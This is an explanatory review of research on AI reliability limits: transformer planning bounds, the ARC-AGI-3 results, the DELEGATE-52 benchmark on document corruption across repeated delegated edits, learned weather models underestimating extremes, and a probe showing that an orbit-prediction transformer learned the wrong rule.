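The estimated limit rose with the size of the models' attention mechanism, as the theory predicts. But the researchers checked this on only four open models, two small and two large, and the large ones also had more layers and many more parameters. The theory's bound on how many states a model can track is also very loose, at about 2¹¹²⁷⁵ for GPT-4o, while 50 steps with 16 items require only about 2²²¹². The researchers therefore have to attribute the failures to a bottleneck at each step rather than to total capacity.

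Access to a tool raised accuracy from 24–42% to 86–94% for the main set of models. The tool was a search program that solved the puzzle outright, so this comparison can't distinguish trouble tracking the items from trouble finding a route.

Corrêa and colleagues collected valid plans with more than 200 steps from models without tools. These plans are the most direct evidence against a general limit of 19 to 31 steps. Many of them probably repeat a simple pattern, so they may be easier per step than permutation puzzles. Still, the limit varies too much between tasks and models to be a fixed property of transformers.

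*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers a rival explanation, arguing that agents fail on long tasks because they pick whichever step looks best at the moment and rarely recover from an early mistake. In fully predictable environments, making agents look ahead and compare whole sequences of steps substantially reduced the problem. This suggests that the cause is how agents choose their steps, which developers can change without a new architecture.

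### What has been proved about sequential decisions

In "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis", Liu and colleagues prove that some decision problems need serial computation. In one such problem, an agent sees two circuits made of AND and OR gates. One is complicated, and the other is a simple chain of *k* gates that all output 1. The agent commits to one circuit and then selects gates from it. If every gate it selects outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it selected. Otherwise it gets nothing.

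To choose well, the agent must determine whether the complicated circuit has a gate that outputs 1 at a depth greater than *k*. Theorists had already proved that even roughly estimating the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 is as hard to do in parallel as any problem in P. Liu and colleagues show that a good agent's choices would provide such an estimate. One could have the agent compare the circuit with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gates, all at the same time, and see where its choice switches. If the agent could make each choice using only parallel computation, the estimate could be computed that way too, which is impossible if TC and P differ.

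It follows that every parallel decision rule earns less than 1% of the best possible reward on some version of this problem. The same is true of any percentage above zero, so settling for an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case.

Like the Rule 110 result, this result is about the worst case, so a parallel rule might still choose correctly for almost every circuit that comes up in practice. The proof also doesn't show that familiar planning tasks are serial in this sense. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes many moves but very little search. The result also doesn't apply to models that write out a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues' framework is less relevant to the hardest planning problems, because the amount of computation matters more there than whether it is serial.

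### ARC-AGI-3 and the role of the test setup

Scores on some planning-heavy tests have risen so fast that a low score is not good evidence of a permanent limit. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal before it can plan. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

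The setup is the software around a model, which controls things like what the model sees and what it can keep from earlier turns. Changing the setup here moved the same model's score by about 30 points, and it can also change which model looks best. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, ahead of Astra's 70.3%.

The gap makes it risky to treat the standard score of 70.3% as a measure of what the model can do. But the model scored 100% with an adapted setup, and a company that uses it with different software may not get the same result. Even the standard score is much higher than the March score, so the adapted setup can't account for most of the progress.

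The way a model is set up can also make it worse at a task it could otherwise do. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan with the best prompt, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time through tools. The researchers proved that acting step by step was no harder in principle, because an agent could read the whole task, write the same plan and then follow it. Across all four models, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The researchers suggest putting a validator between the agent and the environment to block illegal actions, but they have not tested whether agents would then recover.

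## Documents damaged over twenty delegated edits

A validator can replay a plan and find the first illegal move, but no such program exists for most working documents. To be sure that a model preserved every figure when reorganising a long ledger, the user has to compare the two versions line by line, which is the work they hoped to delegate.

In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document stays intact through this kind of delegation. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and several editing tasks that someone in the profession might delegate.

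### Measuring damage by undoing the edit

The researchers paired each editing instruction with another that reverses it. A model that carried out both perfectly would return the original document, so they could grade what the model returned against the original, without having an expert write out the correct result of every edit, as would normally be necessary.

IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* describes one of the documents, the ledger of a nonprofit called Hack Club. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. The second, given in a new session, is to merge the files back into one ledger. The model has no record of the earlier session, and Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that models don't know whether a task is a forward or a backward step. When an edit would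 lose information, such as the original order of sections in a report, the instructions have the model save that information in an extra file.

If *s* is the original ledger and *M* is the model, the procedure is

*t* = *M*(*s*; split), *ŝ* = *M*(*t*; merge), score = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

The function sim is a program that splits both ledgers into entries and measures how well they match, from 0% to 100%. Each domain has its own version, which ignores harmless differences such as extra spaces. The researchers checked that deleting part of a document lowered the score by at least the same proportion. If 20 of 200 entries went missing, for example, the ledger could score at most 90%.

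A full run is ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and cycles through the different edits. Each round trip starts from the previous one's output, so damage carries over, and the score always compares the result with the original. The prompts also include 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the task doesn't need, called distractor files.

### How much survived

All 19 models lost content. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average score of 80.9% after 20 interactions, followed by Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. The average across all models was about 50%.

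Results varied widely between domains. The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scored 98% or higher. Python was the only domain where most models reached that level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 domains. Models struggled in domains such as recipes, fiction and earnings statements.

In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents but 89.9% on everyday ones. It preserved slightly more of documents that repeat the same patterns and slightly less of those that resemble ordinary prose. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, also tended to score slightly lower than local changes. Training may explain some of these differences, because developers can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right. The scoring could also contribute, since each domain has its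 own comparison program and 90% on a recipe may not represent the same amount of damage as 90% on a crystal structure.

GPT 5.4 damaged larger documents more, and the gap widened as edits accumulated. The researchers cut five long documents to several sizes and gave the model the same edits at every size. At about 1,000 tokens, the average score fell from 97.3% after two interactions to 91.4% after 20. At 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1% to 59.9%. The effect of distractor files also grew. Removing them raised the model's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

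The researchers also extended some runs to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 lost about 27 points in the first 20 interactions and another 14 over the next 80, ending at 58.7%. The loss may have slowed partly because these longer runs reused the same edits. New kinds of edit seem to do much more damage than repeating an old one. In a separate test on one environment per domain, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% when it repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times, but at 66.9% when the edits varied.

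### A smooth average made of sudden failures

The average scores decline smoothly, but in an individual run, a model may return the document almost intact for several round trips and then lose a large part of it in the next.

The researchers define a *critical failure* as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. Critical failures caused more than 80% of the total loss for every model. The table shows how common they were.

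| Model | Average score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure by interaction 2 | Runs with a critical failure by interaction 20 | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 18.5% | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT 5 | 48.3% | 14.9% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
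| GPT 4o | 14.7% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Hardly any of Gemini's runs lost close to the average of 19 points. About 62% had no critical failure. The other 38.1% lost an average of about 50 points each to critical failures, or 19.2 points per run when averaged over all runs. Smaller drops added about 3 points per run. These figures count every drop, including some points that the model later regained. A user would have had roughly a 62% chance of getting back a nearly intact document and a 38% chance of getting back about half of one.

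The three best models corrupted an average of 25% of document content. This figure is easy to misread as a frequency, and IT Brew reported it as corrupting data "about one-quarter of the time". For Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, about half of all runs had at least one critical failure, while many of the other runs lost very little.

Small errors accounted for little of the difference between strong and weak models. Every model lost between about 3 and 8 points per run to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash each lost about 3 points this way, but Flash lost 68 points per run to critical failures, while Pro lost only 19. The weakest models are harder to judge on this measure because they lost most of the document early, which left little for small errors to damage.

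The researchers conclude that stronger models delay critical failures and have them in fewer interactions. A low, constant risk at each round trip would also delay failures, so the delay doesn't imply that a failure is building up in every run. If Gemini's 6.5% risk in the first round trip had stayed constant, 49% of its runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth. The actual figure was 38.1%, so the risk seems to have fallen over time, possibly because the most fragile documents fail early.

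There are two reasons for caution about the word "critical". Each round trip produces only one score, so a 30-point drop could come from one disastrous mistake or several moderate ones, in either the split or the merge. A small formatting error could also make a file unreadable to the comparison program and so look like a major loss. The researchers inspected very low scores while building the benchmark and made the programs more tolerant, but they accept that some errors of this kind probably remain.

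Despite these doubts, the results are strong evidence that a gradual average decline can consist largely of abrupt failures. They also make early success less reassuring. As VentureBeat points out, a model can work cleanly for several steps before failing suddenly, so people need to review the document during the work, not only at the end.

### What a short test would have predicted

After two interactions, GPT 5 scored 91.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%, so someone choosing between them at that point would have seen almost no difference. After 20 interactions, GPT 5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%.

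Simple compounding doesn't rescue the short test. If each round trip preserved the same share of the document as the first, the scores after ten would be

- GPT 5: 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41%
- Kimi K2.5: 0.911¹⁰ ≈ 39%

This gets GPT 5 roughly right but underestimates Kimi by 25 points, and it still puts the two models in the wrong order.

GPT 5 had slightly fewer critical failures than Kimi in the first round trip. But among runs with no critical failure in the first round trip, 17% of GPT 5's had one in the second, compared with 9% of Kimi's. A test that stopped after one round trip could not have found this difference.

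Compounding also underestimated other models' scores. It predicts about 56% for GPT 5.4, which kept 71.5%. This is likely in part because the average combines easy and hard documents. Suppose a model preserves half its documents perfectly and keeps 83% of each of the others per round trip. Its average score after one round trip is 91.5%, the same as GPT 5's. After ten, the easy documents are still intact and the hard ones are down to about 16%, so the average is 58%, not the 41% that compounding predicts. Two models with the same first score can thus have very different later scores because one spreads its errors more evenly across documents. Reusing edits in later round trips probably also slows the decline.

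Short tests can make the effect of document size look reversed. After two interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 98.7% on documents of about 6,000 tokens and 97.3% on those of about 1,000. After 20, it scored 72.3% on the larger documents and 91.4% on the smaller ones. The larger documents' early lead was probably chance, since there were only five documents at each size, but an evaluator who stopped after two interactions would have seen no sign of a problem.

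### Damage that is hard to see

How easily a user would notice the damage depends on whether content disappears or changes. For 38 of the domains, the researchers estimated how much of the loss came from deletion and how much from corruption. They counted the document's elements, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, before and after a round trip. The share still present is the *coverage*. Deletion is 100% minus the coverage, and corruption is the coverage minus the score. If a ledger of 100 entries came back with 95 and scored 80%, deletion would account for 5 points of the loss and corruption for 15.

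Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures by type found a smaller difference between models. In both analyses, though, the leading models did most of their damage by corrupting content rather than deleting it.

Shanti Greene, head of data science at the AI company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that agents' operators should compare word counts for documents that aren't supposed to change. This check would catch much of the damage GPT 4o did to documents but much less of the damage Claude did, since altering an amount or date leaves the word count the same.

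Asking another model to compare the two versions is also unreliable. The researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how closely 9,851 edited documents matched their originals in meaning. The rank correlation between its ratings and the exact scores was 0.63, where 1 means that both put the documents in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation fell to 0.47 on documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, where missing text was no longer an easy clue. Simple measures of text overlap reached about 0.40 on the same documents.

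Language-model judges also tended to err in one direction, giving high ratings to badly damaged documents that still looked similar to the originals. These comparisons treat the domain programs as correct, so errors in the programs would lower the correlation too. But the programs would have to be very unreliable to explain a gap this large.

### Whether better tools would prevent it

In the main experiment, a model had to write out the whole edited document, including the parts that should stay the same. A model that can edit files directly shouldn't need to do this, so the researchers gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and run Python programs.

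The tools lowered scores after 20 interactions by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. Scores dropped even though the tools gave models an advantage by letting them leave distractor files unopened. Laban told VentureBeat that models couldn't reliably write programs to handle so many kinds of file. When they couldn't do an edit with a program, they went back to reading and rewriting whole files.

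The developer Simon Willison (simonw) objected to this test in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News thread about the study. He argued that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky procedure with an extra step. Coding agents usually have commands that replace or insert specific text and leave the rest of the file alone. The researchers' setup, which they had described as basic and not optimised, had none.

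Others on Hacker News were less sure that such commands would help. One developer of coding agents doubted that they are any more accurate than a full rewrite. Another user reported that the coding agent Claude Code, which has these commands, still lost code comments when it moved part of a function to another file. These are anecdotes, but the second points to a real difficulty. A replace command works well for correcting one line, but in the ledger task every entry has to move to a new file, so a model must either copy them all or write a program that does. The models could already run Python, and a more carefully designed setup might have got them to use it more.

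Later work on editing tools suggests that targeted edits need checks. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on projects in LaTeX, a format for typesetting scientific papers, and deliberately introduced faults. Its system turns each instruction into a fixed statement of what the model may change, and saves only the exact version it has previewed. In a stress test across several models, the system let none of the faults through. Each method of ordinary targeted editing without these controls let through more than 100, and a safe form of whole-file replacement completed fewer than 5% of the tasks.

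Chen and colleagues call the stress test inconclusive because one of the setups failed. They also say their results show that the tested faults were contained, not that the edited text was correct. A model could still write a wrong figure in a passage it had permission to change. *PatchWrite* (2026) tries to prevent this by restricting each edit to a range of lines and keeping it only if the document still compiles and its numbers match the evidence. The test used one model and miniature articles, so it provides little evidence about long runs of edits.

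The researchers say in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and tools designed for a particular kind of document. This is plausible, but the note gives no figures for how much these measures help. According to VentureBeat, Laban advises developers to build narrow tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger file.

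### Limits of the test and the pace of improvement

The method works only for edits that can be undone, so it leaves out a lot of everyday work, such as shortening a report or improving its style. It also measures whether content survived, not whether the edit was good. A model that returned the ledger unchanged instead of splitting it as instructed would score 100%.

To see how often models avoided the work, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. Models made at least a partial attempt in 93.8% of the steps, but in 16.7% they carried out only part of the instruction. This probably made the edits easier to reverse and the scores slightly too high.

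The test could be harsher than real use because nobody checked the document between steps, as a careful user would. It could also be milder, since many business documents are far longer than 5,000 tokens and the experiments suggest that longer documents would fare worse. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether a person making the same 20 edits would have preserved more. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and says it doesn't measure task success or overall ability.

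The results also don't show that a shortage of serial steps causes the damage. Every edit starts in a new session, and copying an entry from a document in the prompt requires few serial steps. Some edits involve sorting or arithmetic, but the researchers didn't test whether the number of serial steps required predicted the losses.

The speed of improvement is also evidence against a fixed architectural limit. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% after 20 interactions, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. Progress was uneven, as GPT 4.1 had already reached 49.5% by April 2025 and GPT 5 scored slightly lower four months later. GPT 5.4 was the newest OpenAI model in the study, so its score is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Laban told VentureBeat that models will soon reach the top of the benchmark if the trend continues. Laban still expects companies to need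 their own specialised tools after that, because their files are larger and more varied than the ones in DELEGATE-52.

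## Weather forecasts that are good on average and miss extremes

Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather a few days later, whereas someone who delegates a document may never find out what the model damaged. Weather services have checked forecasts this way for decades, with particular attention to rare and dangerous events. Machine-learned forecasts are therefore a good test of whether a system can improve on average while failing where accuracy matters most, and whether anyone would notice. Their performance loss grows as the weather gets more extreme, rather than as the task gets longer.

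### How a learned forecast works and how researchers score it

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move in short time steps. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather, usually without those equations. It takes in the state of the atmosphere, estimates the state six or twelve hours later, and uses that estimate as its next input. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading physics-based model.

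Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which means that it combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate the weather at every point on a global grid. The points are a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Researchers hold back some years from training and measure how far the forecasts for those years are from ERA5, usually with the root mean square error:

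RMSE = √( Σ *w*(*f* − *y*)² / Σ *w* )

Here *f* is the forecast, *y* is the ERA5 value, and *w* is a weight that shrinks towards the poles, where grid cells cover less area.

Rare events hardly affect this average. ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, according to *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). That is about 0.09% of the roughly 179 million land temperatures in the paper's test. Suppose a model's typical error is 2°C everywhere, and its error on the records then triples to 6°C. Ignoring the weights, its overall error rises only from 2.00°C to 2.01°C. If its other errors also shrank by 1%, the overall error would fall to 1.99°C, and the model would appear to have improved.

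A forecast that is too mild also shows no sign of being wrong when it is issued. A forecast of 36°C looks just as reasonable if the next day reaches 41°C as it does if the next day reaches 36°C.

### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed strong storms from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and retrained FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train. They trained 25 models, five on each of five versions of the data.

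The tests covered 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023. The researchers measured each cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and below 970 hPa to Category 5.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
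| A random 25% removed, but all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All samples with strong tropical cyclones removed (also 25%) | Barely stronger than 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the western Pacific | Some skill on western Pacific storms |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the North Atlantic | Some skill on North Atlantic storms |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the models trained on all the data had Lee reaching Category 5, about a day late. All the forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3. When the researchers started these models from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the models forecast that it would weaken towards the strengths in that data.

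The usual scores did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. Sun and colleagues point out that large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine a cyclone's path.

The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging. Models that had seen no strong cyclones in one basin still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though those storms have equally low pressures and were in every training set. They draw their energy from a different process, so the models seem to have transferred knowledge of how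 tropical cyclones behave rather than of low pressure in general.

Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model on one kind of extreme. They expect newer models to have the same limit because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test any.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested three widely used learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on record-breaking weather and compared them with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Besides the heat records, 2020 had 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

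Across all the weather of 2020, every learned model beat HRES on wind speed at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost all lead times. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018.

The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less or, for cold records, hardly at all. This loss is gradual, and a test that counted only ordinary hot days would miss most of it.

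Scoring only the days when a record occurred can be unfair, because a model that always forecast extremes would score well. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms and, in another check, selected cases by what the models had forecast instead of what happened. HRES still performed better. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

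### Why the forecasts come out too mild

A learned model could underestimate extremes because its training data contains too few of them, because its training favors averaged predictions, or because its calculations don't follow the physics.

Sun and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of lacking examples of strong cyclones. The models that lost a random quarter of the data did fine, so the amount of data was not the problem. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference roughly balances the forces from the air's curved path and the Earth's rotation, so the pressure pattern determines the wind speed. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. Breaking it therefore can't be the main reason why only the models without that training failed so badly, though it could contribute to the smaller underestimate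 in the others.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), a direct reply to Zhang and colleagues, makes the case that averaging explains the missed extremes. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 33°C and a 20% chance of reaching 41°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 34.6°C, although the temperature will be either 33°C or 41°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will tend to forecast this mean even if it has learned that 41°C is possible. HRES is a single simulation, so it can forecast 41°C.

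Wessel and colleagues found the same effect in physics-based forecasts. ECMWF also runs an *ensemble*, a set of simulations with slightly different starting points. The ensemble's average had much larger errors than HRES on heat records. The ensemble ran at a lower resolution, which may explain some of the difference, but averaging can clearly make a physics-based forecast too mild.

Zhang and colleagues' results can't fully separate averaging from a failure to go beyond the training data. They interpret the growing errors as a soft cap near the most extreme value in training, but averaging alone could also make errors grow. If the normal temperature is 30°C and averaging shrinks every departure from it by a fifth, the forecast will be 1.6°C too low on a 38°C day and 2.4°C too low on a 42°C day. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, though, because it should matter least at short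 lead times, when there is little uncertainty to average over, and this is where the learned models were furthest behind HRES.

A local record is also a weaker test of extrapolation than a kind of storm the model has never seen. A temperature of 40°C would break records in London but is ordinary in a Baghdad summer, and the results for single ocean basins suggest that a model can apply what it learns in one place to another.

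Finally, the training data may be too mild, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested two models that Google had trained further on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger storms. The models' cyclones still had wind speeds close to those in ERA5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain the models on different data.

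### Forecasts that give probabilities

A learned model can avoid averaging by producing its own ensemble. In the example above, about one forecast in five would show 41°C, so the user would see the danger.

Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

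The choice of reference data affects the ranking. The figures above use ECMWF's operational data, which had 795,818 record-breaking values in 2022. ERA5 had 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, ECMWF's ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. The learned models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although 50% to 52% of the station records were still hotter than anything in their ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's.

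The study covers one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that learned models have trouble extrapolating. They conclude only that any such trouble doesn't currently make the models' probabilistic forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

Results for cyclones are more mixed. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that Chalumeau and colleagues could compare, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's stayed within 10% of the reference.

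Even a score limited to the area around cyclones can miss this weakness. In a separate test on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 differed by only about 1% on a global score. GenCast scored several percent better near cyclones, but it underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

### How hurricane forecasters check rare events

The US National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts after every season. In the report for 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as

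skill = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

where *e*_f is the forecast's error and *e*_b is the error of a simple baseline that relies on past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. This separates worse forecasting from harder storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the centre's errors in predicting wind strength were 40% to 50% above the five-year average at lead times of 60 to 120 hours. The baseline's errors were up to 90% above average, so the centre's skill stayed near its record high.

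The centre also scores forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) in a day. Rapid intensification occurred in about 10% of its Atlantic forecast cases in 2025, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 90% of the time. The centre therefore uses the *critical success index*, which would give that model a score of zero. The index divides the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification by the total of those correct predictions, misses and false alarms.

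The 2025 season was the first in which the centre used AI-based models in its live forecasts. Google DeepMind's hurricane model slightly beat the official Atlantic forecasts of storm paths up to three days ahead, and was about as good on wind strength. ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill on wind strength. Its learned model had none, although it was very good on storm paths, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Learned models are therefore not the only ones that predict storms that are too weak. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, finds that learned models need a later correction or special training to predict realistic wind strengths.

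Results from 2026 also favour the learned models on storm paths. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's model was ahead of all other publicly available models in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. In October, Hurricane Isaias hit Florida as a Category 2 storm. According to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the main physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The learned models also predicted a stronger storm. Isaias is only one storm, and not an unprecedented one, so it is weak evidence about the limit that Sun and colleagues found.

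Weather forecasting shows that some fields do test for gradual loss. Forecasters had measures for rare events before learned models arrived, and the National Weather Service says the US centre tested the new models before relying on them. But the tests that revealed the problem with extremes came after the good average scores. Papers from 2022 already showed learned models beating physics-based ones on average, while Sun and colleagues' experiment appeared in 2025 and Zhang and colleagues' study in 2026. Many earlier tests of extremes had set the threshold at around the 95th percentile, a level exceeded on one day in 20.

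## Accurate predictions of orbits and molecules from the wrong rule

Learned weather models do well on ordinary days and worse on extremes. More generally, a model can learn a rule that works only on cases like its training data. Researchers have looked for this problem in planetary orbits, where physicists know the right rule exactly, and in the binding of drug molecules to proteins, where a wrong prediction can waste months of laboratory work.

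### Predicting where a planet will be

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones.

On new solar systems, the model's R² (the share of the variation in positions that its predictions captured) was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets often move little between observations. Predicting that every planet stays put removes about 99.8% of the squared error of always guessing an orbit's average position. The model's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming no movement one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

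In the 17th century, Kepler could predict planetary positions well without Newton's laws by fitting ellipses to them. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned anything like Newton's law.

### The inductive-bias probe

An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. The probe gives a model very few examples of a new task and looks at how it fills in the rest. For orbits, it works like this:

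1. The researchers choose the *state*, meaning the quantities that matter under the correct theory. Here these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In each task, the answer is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. They fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. Every copy predicts answers for the same new inputs.
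5. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measure how close the copies' answers are.
6. They do the same for an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state, and compare the results.

If *m*_D is the copy trained on task *D*, the closeness of inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ is

*I*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = −average over *D* of (*m*_D(*x*ᵢ) − *m*_D(*x*ⱼ))²

A model that generalises from the state should give similar answers for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle does. Instead, the transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

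The researchers also compared five architectures on two simpler problems. One was tracking a walker on a line of two to five positions, and the other was the board game Othello. They scored whether a model gave the same answer for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Model | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
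|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The line scores are for five positions. An ordinary test would have missed almost all of these differences, because every model's top choice was a legal move 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Scores on the line were high with few positions and dropped as the researchers added more. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the ability as fading fast.

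The Othello results suggest why the models could play legally without tracking the whole board. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Training a model to predict next moves does little to make it distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

### Asking for the force

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

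*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

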